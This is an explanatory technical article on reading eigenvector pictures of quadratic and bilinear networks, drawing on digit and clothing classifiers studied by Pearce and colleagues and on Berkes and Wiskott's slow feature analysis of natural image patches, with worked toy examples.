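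Preprocessing can change what a dark area of the image contributes to v·x. In raw MNIST, dark pixels are zero and add nothing. Many programs subtract the average brightness from the images, which makes the background negative. A dark area under a red part of the pattern then adds to v·x, because a negative pixel value multiplies a negative weight. Checking what the signs mean therefore requires the pixel values that the network receives.

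### Two slants in one picture

The workshop paper's patterns for the digit 1 include a clear example of one eigenvector with two features. Pearce and colleagues observe that the positive eigenvectors after the first contain strokes like a 1 at various slants, and that the blue and red parts can represent 1s of different slants, particularly in the second positive eigenvector. A 1 that matches the blue stroke has a positive dot product and a 1 that matches the red stroke has a negative one, but the term adds to the score in both cases. A 1 whose slant lies between the two overlaps with both strokes, so it may get little of its score from this term and most from others.

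They describe such eigenvectors as polysemantic, a term in interpretability research for a component that responds to several unrelated features. The XOR-like response makes this possible, and the requirement that eigenvectors be at right angles can make it unavoidable. As a simple illustration, let p₁ be the brightness of a left-leaning stroke and p₂ that of a right-leaning one, and suppose that the network computes

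score = p₁² + p₂² − 0.4p₁p₂

The formula for the score gives the two slants equal weight and subtracts a little when both are present. The interaction matrix is [[1, −0.2], [−0.2, 1]]. Its eigenvectors, before scaling to length one, are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.2, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.8. The first picture shows one slant in blue and the other in red, and the second shows both in the same colour. Neither picture shows one slant alone, although the formula treats the slants as two separate features with a small interaction.

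A 1 that leans left or right gets 0.6 from the first eigenvector and 0.4 from the second, for a total of 1. An image with both strokes gets nothing from the first and 1.6 from the second. Both terms are needed to see how the network treats the slants. An interaction of any size between two equally weighted features produces the same two eigenvectors. Without an interaction, the two eigenvalues are equal, and any two directions at right angles are equally good eigenvectors.

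Pearce and colleagues recognise this difficulty in general terms. They write that some features could be split among several eigenvectors, because the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, and that it may be best to interpret an eigenvector together with others that tend to be active on the same images. They leave the study of which eigenvectors are active together to future work.

They also propose a thought experiment in which each digit occupies only one quadrant of the image. They expect that a single eigenvector would then contain a feature in each quadrant. An image of a digit in the top left quadrant is zero everywhere else, so its dot product with the pattern depends only on the pattern's top left quadrant. The other features don't interfere, so one squared dot product can serve as four detectors.

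If every image had ink in only one quadrant, the colours in one quadrant of the pattern would have no fixed relation to those in another. Reversing the colours in the top left quadrant alone would change the detector but not the term for any image. There would be 16 ways to choose the signs of the four quadrants, or eight if one ignores a reversal of the whole pattern, and all of them would give the same term for each image. The relative colours of two pixels are informative about the data only if some images have ink in both places.

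Nobody appears to have run the quadrant experiment, but the ICLR paper includes a loosely related one. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to about seven pixels in each direction, similar patterns appeared at different positions in separate eigenvectors. This is consistent with their expectation for quadrants, because digits shifted by that amount still overlap, so a single detector covering several positions would suffer from interference. They expect the problem to be more serious in language models, where each input contains only a few of the many possible words.

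### Terms that cancel

The first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to 4s, which is misleading on its own because it suggests that the network confuses the two digits. Pearce and colleagues point to the first negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image. A 4 has a horizontal bar there and a 1 usually doesn't, so they expect the negative term to cancel the positive one for 4s and leave the score of a 1 largely intact.

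An invented three-pixel network shows how this could work. Let p₁ and p₂ be two upright strokes and p₃ a crossbar, and let the score for a 1 be

score = (p₁ + p₂)² − 4p₃²

A 1 with a single upright stroke is (1, 0, 0), and an open-topped 4 with two uprights and a crossbar is (1, 1, 1). The positive term is 1 for the digit 1 and 4 for the digit 4, so a list of the most activating images would put the 4 first. The negative term is 0 for the digit 1 and −4 for the digit 4, which makes the final scores 1 and 0, and the network correctly ranks the 1 above the 4. The 4 comes first in the positive term only because it has more ink in the places the detector covers. This may also partly explain the real network's behavior, since a 1 has fewer bright pixels than most digits.

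The cancellation in the real network is still a hypothesis. Pearce and colleagues base it on the pictures and do not give the size of the two terms for the three 4s. Measuring them would be simple. It would also be worth adding up the remaining terms, because several small ones could together have the same effect as one large one. The cancellation need not be complete, because the network answers correctly as long as the score for a 4 is higher than the score for a 1.

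Some computations always need a pair of terms with opposite signs. Suppose that a network should respond only when two strokes are both present, which it can do by multiplying them:

p₁p₂ = ¼(p₁ + p₂)² − ¼(p₁ − p₂)²

The positive eigenvector shows both strokes in the same colour, and the negative one shows them in different colours. When each stroke is either absent or fully bright, their product is the logical operation AND. If both are present, the positive term is 1 and the negative term is 0. If only one is present, the positive term is ¼ and the XOR-like negative term cancels it with −¼. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would wrongly conclude that either stroke alone raises the score.

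In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues found this arrangement in a small language model. One of the model's output features depends on a negation, such as "not", combined with a sentiment word. The feature's interaction matrix has two prominent eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel, but adding a negation makes the positive term much larger. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. Even here, the smaller terms from the other eigenvectors matter, since the sum of the two main terms correlates at 0.66 with the feature's full activation.

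Negative terms can also determine which class scores highest. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 contributed about equally to their scores, and 5 scored highest because its negative eigenvectors subtracted far less than those of the other digits. In their other case study, a 2 that the network mistook for a 7, the negative terms made little difference.

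The sign of an eigenvalue is evidence for or against a class only when compared with the other classes. Adding the same multiple of the input's squared length, c|x|², to all ten scores would leave the ranking of the classes unchanged for every image. The pictures would also stay the same, because Q + cI (where I is the identity matrix) has the same eigenvectors as Q. But every eigenvalue would rise by c, and a large enough c would make all of them positive. Penalising large weights in training discourages such additions, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores have no common part.

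Subtracting one score's interaction matrix from another's removes whatever the two scores have in common. Consider the matrix for 3 minus 8. For an image that matches either colour of an eigenvector's pattern, that eigenvector's term favours a 3 over an 8 if its eigenvalue is positive, and an 8 over a 3 if it is negative. Using 8 minus 3 instead reverses the sign of every eigenvalue but doesn't change the eigenvectors.

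## Patterns from handwritten digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues published most of the existing pictures. Their workshop paper covers all ten digits and seven of the Fashion-MNIST classes. The ICLR paper shows fewer classes but describes several digits in more detail. With a few marked exceptions, the pictures come from networks that they trained with random noise and a penalty on large weights, and both choices affect how the pictures look.

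### Strokes and whole digits

The ICLR paper describes the digit 5 most fully, showing its four most important positive and four most important negative eigenvectors. The first two positive patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, each at a different position. Pearce and colleagues compare them to Gabor filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that respond to a line or edge with a certain position and orientation. The third and fourth positive patterns respond to the bottom segment of the digit.

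Using two patterns for one stroke makes sense if people draw that stroke at different heights. Each pattern has fixed pixel weights, so it can't shift to match the stroke's height. Because both eigenvalues are positive, a top stroke in either position raises the score for a 5.

Pearce and colleagues call the negative patterns for the 5 "somewhat less intuitive". These patterns generally correspond to features that indicate some other digit. One shows an upward curve in the top right quadrant, where a 5 would have its horizontal stroke.

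An appendix to the ICLR paper adds the digits 2, 4 and 6. Some positive patterns match one part of the digit, such as the first for the 2, which matches the bottom. Others match an archetype of the whole digit, such as the second for the 6. The negative patterns tend to match a part that would turn the digit into another. Pearce and colleagues give the example of the first negative pattern for the 4, where ink would most likely make the digit a 9. They don't name the part, but it is presumably the bar that closes the top of the 4.

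These four digits have similar spectra. The table gives their largest positive and negative eigenvalues, as labelled in the plots, and the next labelled value after each.

| Digit | Largest positive | Next positive | Largest negative | Next negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

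For all four digits, the largest negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than the largest positive one. The main galleries in both papers show only the top positive pattern of each class, so a similar gallery of these digits would leave out the term with the largest absolute eigenvalue. The 4 is the clearest case, because the pattern that separates it from a 9 has an eigenvalue of −0.22, much larger in absolute value than any other labelled value in the table. However, eigenvalues measure strength in the embedding space, and the order could change if strength were measured in pixels.

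The top pattern for the digit 2 differs between the two papers. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues list 0, 2, 3 and 6 as digits whose patterns resemble the full digit, and 4 and 5 as digits whose patterns emphasise certain parts. In the ICLR paper, the first pattern for the 2 matches only the bottom of the digit. This may be because the papers rank the eigenvectors differently. The workshop gallery shows the positive eigenvector with the highest mean activation, which favours complete digits, while the ICLR paper sorts by eigenvalue. The networks also differ in width and in the noise they received.

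These descriptions mix what anyone can see, such as where the blue and red areas are, with what Pearce and colleagues infer. Matching a blue area to the top stroke of a 5 is an interpretation, though an easy one to agree with. The claim that ink in a certain place would turn a 4 into a 9 also draws on knowledge of handwriting, and the picture alone doesn't show that the network uses the pattern to reject 9s. Comparing that eigenvector's average activation on 4s and 9s would be a direct check. Pearce and colleagues present their survey of the pictures as a qualitative assessment, and on the web page about the paper they show one pattern each for 0, 1, 5 and 6 as examples of "very interpretable structure from the weights alone".

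Pearce and colleagues connect the pictures to measured activations for individual images, including the 2 that the network mistook for a 7. They say the network recognises a 2 mostly by its bottom line and the curve at its top, and this image has only part of each. Its top stroke is flatter than usual and its slanted stroke is closer to vertical, so it activates the top pattern for the 7 more strongly than the patterns for the 2. They measured the activations but inferred which strokes caused them by looking at the pictures.

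Patterns can also belong to a mixture of classes. To find the mixtures that matter most, Pearce and colleagues rearranged the layer's three-dimensional array of weights into a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the output directions with the strongest weights. The strongest direction roughly separates 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical stroke, from digits with a prominent horizontal stroke, especially 5. The second strongest separates digits by the orientation of their top stroke. The weaker directions often highlight parts of digits that are harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues judge the MNIST results no easier to interpret than the patterns for single digits, but expect the method to be more useful when there are many more classes.

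### A few large eigenvalues

Each digit in the ICLR paper has 512 eigenvalues, and the plots show the largest 20 of each sign. Pearce and colleagues report that only a small fraction are large enough to matter, which is why a few eigenvector images can summarize a digit. They also found that only a small fraction matter in the workshop paper's narrower networks. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, by Abohwo and Mosen, shows similar spectra for the digits 5 to 9 in a network with a modified layer.

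One eigenvector image per digit gives an incomplete idea of what the network has learned. The four largest negative eigenvalues for the 5 are −0.18, −0.16, −0.13 and −0.10, a gradual decline with no obvious cutoff. By contrast, the network that compares images with a particular handwritten 1 and its negative has a largest eigenvalue of 0.19, and the next positive one is 0.02. That task has a single right answer, which one squared dot product can compute almost alone, whereas recognising a 5 involves several strokes that vary from writer to writer.

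### Edges in clothing

The clothing patterns are much more localized than the digit patterns and concentrate on particular parts of a garment. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues mention the neck and sleeves of shirts, pullovers and coats, and the gap between the legs of trousers. In the ICLR paper, they describe the top clothing patterns as edge detectors and say they rely on the XOR-like response of a squared dot product.

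An edge is a place where the brightness changes sharply. The simplest edge detector is a blue pixel next to a red pixel, with the pattern (1, −1), which gives the term (p₁ − p₂)². This term is near zero when both pixels lie on the garment or both lie on the background, because they are about equally bright. It is large when one pixel lies on the garment and the other on the background, whichever is brighter. In a real pattern, a blue band and a red band run side by side along the garment's outline, and the dot product adds up the contrast along the whole edge before the network squares the sum.

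The gap between the legs has two edges close together. In an invented example, three pixels lie in a row across the legs, one on the left leg, one in the gap and one on the right leg, and the pattern is (½, −1, ½) with an eigenvalue of 1.

| Image | Pixels | g·p | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers with a clear gap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Dress | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Trousers with a half-bright gap | (1, ½, 1) | ½ | ¼ |
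| Darker trousers with a clear gap | (½, 0, ½) | ½ | ¼ |
| Narrow bright strip | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

With a pattern that has blue on both legs and nothing in the gap, the dress would contribute as much as the trousers. Adding red in the gap cancels the dress's contribution. The fourth row shows that the arrangement works less well for darker garments. They have less contrast with the black background of Fashion-MNIST images, and halving the contrast cuts the contribution to a quarter. The last row shows that a narrow bright strip, perhaps a very slim dress, would contribute as much as a pair of trousers, so the network would need other terms to tell them apart.

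Edges are probably so prominent in the clothing patterns because pullovers, coats and shirts differ mostly in outline. They all fill the middle of the image, so a bright pixel there does little to distinguish them. A digit is a thin line on an empty background, so the position of the ink helps identify it. The difference between clothing and digits is still a matter of degree. In their discussion, Pearce and colleagues also call the top digit patterns edge detectors for strokes, which fits the striped patterns for the top of the 5.

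Bands of opposite colour cancel on an evenly bright area only if they have equal total weight. This is hard to judge by eye, but adding up the pattern's entries would show it. A sum near zero means the pattern detects edges and ignores even brightness, while a large sum means it also responds to evenly bright areas. Testing whether the network uses the gap between the legs to tell trousers from dresses would also require images of both.

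Abohwo and Mosen show top patterns for the digits 1 to 5 and for trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats and sandals, the same ten classes as in the ICLR gallery. They judge by eye that the patterns correspond to distinct classes. Two-layer bilinear networks they trained for comparison classified 97.8 per cent of the digits correctly, but only 84.6 per cent of the clothing.

### Border pixels and input noise

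The pictures look much worse when Pearce and colleagues train a network without regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting chance details of its training data. In the workshop paper, the unregularised patterns are grainy and have large values near the border of the image, where digits rarely have any ink. They suggest that the network may be overfitting to unusual images, learning details that don't hold for digits in general.

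This could happen if, for example, a border pixel is bright in only 20 of the 60,000 training images. A large weight on that pixel can correct the network's answers for those 20 images. In the other 59,980, the pixel is black and adds nothing to the dot product, so little in training keeps the weight small. The network has learned the resulting patch of colour from very few examples, whereas the weights on pixels that are dark in every training image are left over from initialization.

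Adding independent random noise to every pixel makes such a weight costly. If ε is the noise, the detector now returns

g·(p + ε) = g·p + g·ε

and the random part, g·ε, has a variance of σ²|g|², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Take a pattern with 99 pixels of weight 1 and one border pixel of weight 10. Then |g|² is 99 + 100, and the border pixel causes just over half of the random variance in every image, although it is useful in only 20. A network trained under these conditions does better with a small weight there.

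In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues added what they call latent noise to the inputs of every layer, including the embedding and the classification head. The noise had about a third of the standard deviation of the inputs. They took the idea from a finding by Bricken and co-authors that noise helps autoencoders develop sparse features, and hypothesised that noise between layers would force each layer to pass on stronger and more robust signals. The noise removed the large border values and much of the graininess, and raised validation accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent.

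That improvement is small, only 29 images if the validation set is the standard 10,000 test images. Pearce and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for each condition and do not indicate how much accuracy varies between training runs. The pictures change far more noticeably than the accuracy does.

Weight decay alone reduced the fine graininess but also lowered accuracy. Combining it with latent noise produced the cleanest pictures, with the same accuracy as no regularisation. The other pictures in the workshop paper come from networks trained with both.

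For the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues compared five levels of pixel noise, from none to a norm of 1. They put the norm of an average digit at about 0.3, which must be an average per pixel, since an MNIST digit with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a Euclidean norm of about 9. The strongest noise has roughly three times the norm of the digit and leaves it badly distorted but still recognisable. From no noise to the strongest, the test accuracies were 97.6, 98.1, 98.1, 97.8 and 97.2 per cent.

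As the noise increases, the patterns look more like digits, while accuracy rises and then falls. At the highest noise level, the network is less accurate than the one trained without noise, even though its patterns look much more like digits.

### Other noise and altered training images

Independent noise in every pixel gave the best compromise between accuracy and readable patterns. Pearce and colleagues also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and found that both accuracy and the pictures were worse. Perlin noise, which brightens or darkens smooth patches of the image, did worst and didn't fix the overfitting.

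The variance calculation may explain why Perlin noise failed. Perlin noise changes neighbouring pixels by almost the same amount, so its effects on a pattern with a weight of 10 on one border pixel and −10 on the next nearly cancel. With independent noise they don't cancel, and the two pixels together add 200σ² to the variance. The calculation doesn't explain the result for salt-and-pepper noise, which also lights up border pixels at random, and Pearce and colleagues don't explain it either.

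Noise added to the activations inside the network had no measurable effect, which makes the hypothesis behind latent noise look weaker. Latent noise also included noise on the pixels, which may have produced most of the improvement in the workshop paper. Pearce and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to networks as shallow as theirs.

Dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero during training, didn't seem to affect the networks either, and they still overfit even when the share exceeded one half. This is not very surprising, because setting values to zero never brightens a dark border pixel, so a large weight there is still harmless for nearly all images. Pearce and colleagues suspect that dropout might matter more in larger networks or in those with little spare capacity.

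Altering the training images has effects of another kind. Pearce and colleagues tried three alterations, each at several strengths and each with and without pixel noise:

- Shifting the digits, by up to about 7 pixels in each direction, stretches the patterns and makes them smoother. They chose this limit because larger shifts generally push important parts of the digit out of the image.
- Rotating them, by up to 40 degrees, makes the patterns broader. The published example is the 5, since a rotated 0 looks much the same as an upright one.
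- Blurring them makes the patterns slightly smoother and otherwise changes little.

Without noise, none of the three prevents overfitting at the border. Shifting and blurring only turn the isolated border pixels into smoother patches, which makes the problem harder to see because a smooth patch looks more like a deliberate feature than a single bright pixel. The effects also combine as expected, so blurring and rotating together produces smooth, curved patterns.

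Large shifts also raise the number of important eigenvectors, because the network then has copies of the same pattern at different positions. No pattern dominates the spectrum of the shifted example, where the labelled eigenvalues shrink in size from 0.14 to 0.09 on the positive side and from −0.13 to −0.09 on the negative side. If several of its eigenvectors look similar, the network probably detects one stroke that can be in several places, though a reader might conclude that it detects several strokes of the same shape in one digit.

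### Conflicting accounts of noise and weight decay

The ICLR paper contradicts itself about how noise affects the spectrum. In the main text, Pearce and colleagues write that more noise gives "a lower-rank eigenvalue spectrum", meaning that fewer eigenvectors matter, and cite Appendix E for support. But in Appendix E, they report that input noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay reduces it. The contradiction remains in the June 2025 revision.

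The appendix is the better guide, because it contains a measurement. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of noise and weight decay and computed an effective number of eigenvalues for each:

N = (Σᵢ |λᵢ|)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If k eigenvalues have the same absolute value and the rest are zero, N is exactly k. Other spectra give values in between. Across the trained networks, N ranges from close to zero to about 180, out of 512.

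N is sensitive to small eigenvalues when there are many of them. A spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1 and 511 eigenvalues of 0.01 has an N of about 36, although a plot would show a single large value. This may explain the two statements, because a spectrum with only a few prominent values can look low-rank on a plot and still have a high N.

A rough calculation agrees with the appendix. If a score has pixel matrix M with eigenvalues μᵢ, adding noise ε to the pixels gives the score a term εᵀMε that depends only on the noise. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², this term has variance 2σ⁴ Σᵢ μᵢ². Replacing one eigenvalue of 1 with eight of ⅛ keeps the total the same but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to ⅛, so noise favours many small eigenvalues over a few large ones.

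Weight decay has the opposite effect. A hidden unit whose two rows are parallel contributes one eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ is the product of the lengths of the two rows and the unit's output weight. For a given λ, the sum of squared weights is smallest when all three are equal in size, which gives 3|λ|^(2/3). This sum is 3 for one unit with an eigenvalue of 1, but 6 for eight units with eigenvalues of ⅛. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours a few large eigenvalues. Both calculations ignore how well the network fits the data, and the second also ignores the embedding, so they show only the direction of each effect.

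The published spectra thus have few large eigenvalues partly because of how the networks were trained. The ICLR paper's standard weight decay is 1.0, the top of the range in its appendix. Pearce and colleagues recommend weight decay because it can reduce the long tail of unimportant eigenvalues to zero, which leaves fewer pictures to examine.

The second disagreement is between the two papers, over how weight decay affects the pictures. In the workshop paper, weight decay makes the patterns less grainy, and combining it with noise cleans them up further. In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues write that weight decay does not significantly affect the eigenvectors, and they do not comment on the difference.

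One possible explanation is that weight decay was much stronger in the earlier networks. Both papers use the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. The workshop paper uses a setting of 0.5 and batches of 100 images, which gives 600 steps per pass through the data. Before the learning rate begins to fall, one pass shrinks a weight that receives no other training signal by about 26 per cent. The ICLR paper uses a setting of 1.0, but its batches of 2,048 images give only 30 steps per pass, which shrink the same weight by about 3 per cent. Its decay per pass is therefore roughly ten times weaker, despite the higher setting. If the graininess consists mostly of leftover initial weights, the stronger decay would remove it and the weaker one might not.

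Pearce and colleagues' measure may also have contributed, because it ignores where the pixels are. The appendix applies the formula for N to the entries of the top five patterns, which gives an effective number of pixels, between about 280 and 400 out of 784. Noise changes this number a lot, while weight decay hardly changes it. Shuffling the pixels of a smooth pattern would make it grainy without changing N, so weight decay could make the patterns visibly smoother without affecting this measure.

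Training a few networks on the same batches with several strengths of weight decay would probably settle how decay affects the pictures. Until then, the safest conclusion is that input noise reliably improves them and weight decay helps in some settings.

### Equal accuracy with different pictures

Accuracy is a poor guide to what a network's eigenvectors look like. In the ICLR paper's tests without noise, rotating the training images raised accuracy from 97.6 to as much as 98.0 per cent. Noise without rotation gave a similar accuracy, up to 98.1 per cent, but removed the patches at the border, which rotation left in place. Over all the combinations of noise with shifts, rotations and blurring, accuracy stayed between 96.7 and 98.2 per cent, while the patterns ranged from scattered border pixels to smooth strokes.

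Test accuracy does little to reveal large weights near the border of the image, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. Ink near the border is rare in both, so those weights seldom affect an answer. They matter when an image does have marks there, and Pearce and colleagues used them to design changes to images that make the network misclassify them.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues conclude that many different sets of weights perform equally well and that regularisation may help to find the more interpretable ones. On this view, the legible strokes in the published catalogue depend on how the networks were trained, and an equally accurate network could have learned much less tidy patterns. An untidy pattern, such as one full of border pixels, still correctly shows weights that the network has, which is why Pearce and colleagues propose looking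 at the top patterns to detect overfitting.

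## Patterns from natural image patches, and the effect of linear terms

Eigenvector pictures of quadratic functions predate the digit classifiers by almost two decades. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) drew them for functions learned from patches of natural images, as a model of cells in the visual cortex, in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*. These functions were learned without class labels and contain linear terms, which the digit classifiers lack. Linear terms affect which inputs raise the output most and what the colours in a picture mean.

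### Learning from a moving window

Berkes and Wiskott moved a small window over 36 photographs of natural subjects such as trees, flowers, animals and water, shifting, rotating and zooming it from frame to frame. They collected 250,000 frames and rescaled each to 16 by 16 pixels. *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2005) describes such sequences in more detail. For the 2006 analysis, Berkes and Wiskott reduced each frame from 256 pixel values to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. They also whitened these numbers, which removes the correlations between them and gives each a variance of one.

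They then applied slow feature analysis, a method that looks for functions whose output changes as slowly as possible over time. If y(t) is a function's output at time t and ⟨ ⟩ stands for an average over time, the method minimises

⟨(dy/dt)²⟩ subject to ⟨y⟩ = 0 and ⟨y²⟩ = 1

The condition on ⟨y²⟩ rules out a constant output, which would be perfectly slow but carry no information. Each later function must also be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, so the method returns a list of functions ordered from slowest to fastest. Berkes and Wiskott call these functions units.

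The search covers all second-degree polynomials of the 50 inputs. Apart from its constant, each polynomial has 1,325 coefficients: 1,275 for squares and products of inputs, and 50 for single inputs. The output is linear in these coefficients, so standard linear algebra finds the best ones without gradual training.

A unit receives one frame at a time, so it can't slow its output by averaging over several. Individual pixels change quickly as the window moves, so a slow unit has to respond to something that lasts longer, such as the presence of stripes with a certain orientation.

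Berkes and Wiskott write each unit as

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

where H is a symmetric matrix, f a vector and c a constant. H is twice the interaction matrix Q, so its eigenvalues μ are twice as large, and an input of length one along an eigenvector gets ½μ from the quadratic term. They converted each unit to pixels before they computed the eigenvectors. The patterns are therefore at right angles in pixel space, unlike the projected patterns of the digit classifiers. The pixel version of H has 256 rows but at most 50 nonzero eigenvalues, because the other 206 directions were lost in the reduction.

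### Two patterns a quarter cycle apart

Berkes and Wiskott use two units as their main examples. The table gives the four largest eigenvalues of each sign.

| Unit | Positive eigenvalues | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56, 6.54, 4.72, 4.64 | −5.00, −4.96, −3.74, −3.69 |
| 28 | 12.23, 12.10, 6.38, 6.24 | −12.03, −11.72, −8.08, −7.93 |

The first eigenvector of Unit 4 looks like a Gabor pattern, a set of stripes that fades out towards its edges. The second is the same pattern with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The two eigenvectors with the most negative eigenvalues are also Gabor patterns, but their stripes run at right angles to those of the first two. Unit 4 therefore responds to stripes of one orientation, and stripes at right angles to these lower its output.

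The near-equality of 6.56 and 6.54 is as important as the pictures. A grating is a pattern of regular stripes, and its phase φ says where in the cycle the stripes begin. If a grating has the same orientation and stripe width as the two eigenvectors, its dot products with them are approximately A cos φ and A sin φ, where A depends on its contrast. If both eigenvalues equal μ, the two terms add up to

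½μA²cos²φ + ½μA²sin²φ = ½μA²

The sum of the two terms does not depend on the phase of the stripes. As the stripes move, each term varies between zero and ½μA², but one rises by exactly as much as the other falls.

A row of four pixels is enough to show this. The detectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a quarter cycle apart, and we add the squares of their dot products with the row.

| Image | First square | Second square | Sum |
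|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single bright pixel gives the same sum in every position, while finer stripes and uniform brightness give zero. A reader who saw only the first pattern would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the second and fourth pixels.

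The two eigenvectors therefore need to be interpreted as a pair. A squared dot product gives the same result for a grating and its negative, which is the same grating shifted by half a cycle. The second pattern covers the positions in between. If the two eigenvalues were exactly equal, any rotation of the pair within its plane would give equally valid eigenvectors, so the phase in either picture would not show which phase the unit prefers.

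Berkes and Wiskott checked the invariance by gradually turning the best input for Unit 4 into the pattern a quarter cycle away, keeping the norm constant. The final output was 99.6 per cent of the maximum, close to the 99.7 per cent expected from the ratio of the two eigenvalues. When they turned the input the other way, into the negative of that pattern, the final output was 99.5 per cent of the maximum. The quadratic term has the same value for a pattern and its negative, so the difference between the two outputs must come from the linear term.

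In Unit 28, the first two patterns have vertical stripes in the bottom half of the patch, and the last two have vertical stripes in the top half. Vertical edges raise the output when they are in the bottom half and lower it when they are in the top half. Going by the eigenvalues, the quadratic term is about 6.1 for the first pattern alone. Adding the last pattern, which extends the stripes into the top half, reduces it to 0.1. Physiologists call a cell end-inhibited if it responds less when a stripe becomes too long.

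The energy model, an older idea, squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. Adelson and Bergen (1985) proposed it in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* to explain how people see movement. Their filters respond to patterns in space and time, and the squared outputs of two filters a quarter cycle apart add up to a measure of motion energy. The energy model also became the standard model of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a bar of a certain orientation anywhere within a small region. The model has only two terms, both positive, so it can't reproduce the inhibition in Units 4 and 28.

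### What the patterns owe to the images

Control experiments in the 2005 study suggest that the edge-like patterns learned from photographs come from the window's movement rather than from the units learning the outlines of objects. Berkes and Wiskott repeated the learning with every combination of shifting, rotating and zooming the window. Gabor-like optimal stimuli appeared whenever the window shifted, even without rotation or zoom, but never without shifting. Rotation alone produced circular patterns, and zoom alone produced small spots in the centre.

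They then replaced the photographs with random noise in which, as in natural images, coarse variations in brightness are stronger than fine ones. The noise contained no objects or outlines, yet the results were almost the same, so the Gabor patterns seem to depend on the movement of the window and on the correlations between pairs of pixels. If a unit's output does not depend on phase, it changes slowly as the window shifts, which would explain why the movement matters so much.

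The reduction to 50 components could also produce structure, since it removes the finest detail from every picture. To test this, Berkes and Wiskott used smaller patches of 10 by 10 pixels without reduction. Most of the first 100 units still had Gabor-like optimal stimuli and were insensitive to phase. The exceptions included two that responded to average brightness and two whose optimal stimuli had a bright region in one corner.

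### The optimal stimulus when there is a linear term

Without a linear term, the input of a given norm that raises the output most is the first eigenvector, scaled to that norm. A linear term changes this because it grows in proportion to the input's norm, while the quadratic term grows with the square of the norm.

To find the optimal stimulus, one maximises g(x) over all inputs of norm r, which form a sphere. At the maximum, no movement along the sphere can raise g, so the gradient Hx + f must point along x itself:

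Hx + f = κx, or (κI − H)x = f

Here κ is an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier. For a maximum it can't be smaller than the largest eigenvalue, μ₁. In terms of the eigenvectors vᵢ of H, the solution is

x = Σᵢ (vᵢ·f)/(κ − μᵢ) vᵢ

Raising κ shrinks every coefficient, so the norm of x falls. Bisection between μ₁ and μ₁ + |f|/r therefore finds the κ that gives norm r. When r is small, κ is large, so the denominators are nearly equal and x points almost along f. As r grows, κ approaches μ₁ and x turns toward the first eigenvector.

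The function g = x₁² + 2x₂ shows the change. Since x₁² = r² − x₂² on the sphere,

g = r² − x₂² + 2x₂ = r² + 1 − (x₂ − 1)²

which is largest when x₂ is as close to 1 as the norm allows.

| Norm | Optimal stimulus | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | (0, ½) | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| √2 | (±1, 1) | 3 |
| 10 | (±9.95, 1) | 101 |

The only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 0), so an eigenvector picture would show only the first pixel. At norms up to 1, the best input uses only the second pixel. At norm √2 it uses both pixels equally, and at norm 10 it lies almost along the eigenvector.

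The search procedure also fails on this example. Berkes and Wiskott state that the search always has exactly one solution, but here f has no component along the first eigenvector, and no κ above μ₁ gives a norm greater than 1. One has to set κ equal to μ₁, which fixes x₂ at 1, and then choose x₁ to reach the required norm. Learned weights will seldom make that component of f exactly zero.

Because the answer depends on the norm, Berkes and Wiskott use the average norm of the training inputs. They found that at the optimal stimulus, the quadratic term was the largest of the three in all but the first two of the 50 units. The first unit essentially computes average brightness, a linear function, and the second subtracts roughly the square of average brightness from a constant. Over 90,000 test inputs, the quadratic term was on average larger than the linear one in all but four units. So for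 most units, the first eigenvector and the optimal stimulus look nearly the same. Berkes and Wiskott warn that this may not hold elsewhere, and cite recordings from the gerbil ear in which both terms were present.

### How a bias breaks the symmetry of the colours

Biases create linear terms in a bilinear layer. If a hidden unit has rows w and v and biases b and c, its output is

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + (cw + bv)·x + bc

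In an ordinary layer, a bias only adds a constant before the nonlinear function, but in a bilinear layer it also adds a linear term to the output, as Pearce and colleagues point out. When the two rows are equal and both biases are b, the output is (v·x + b)² instead of (v·x)².

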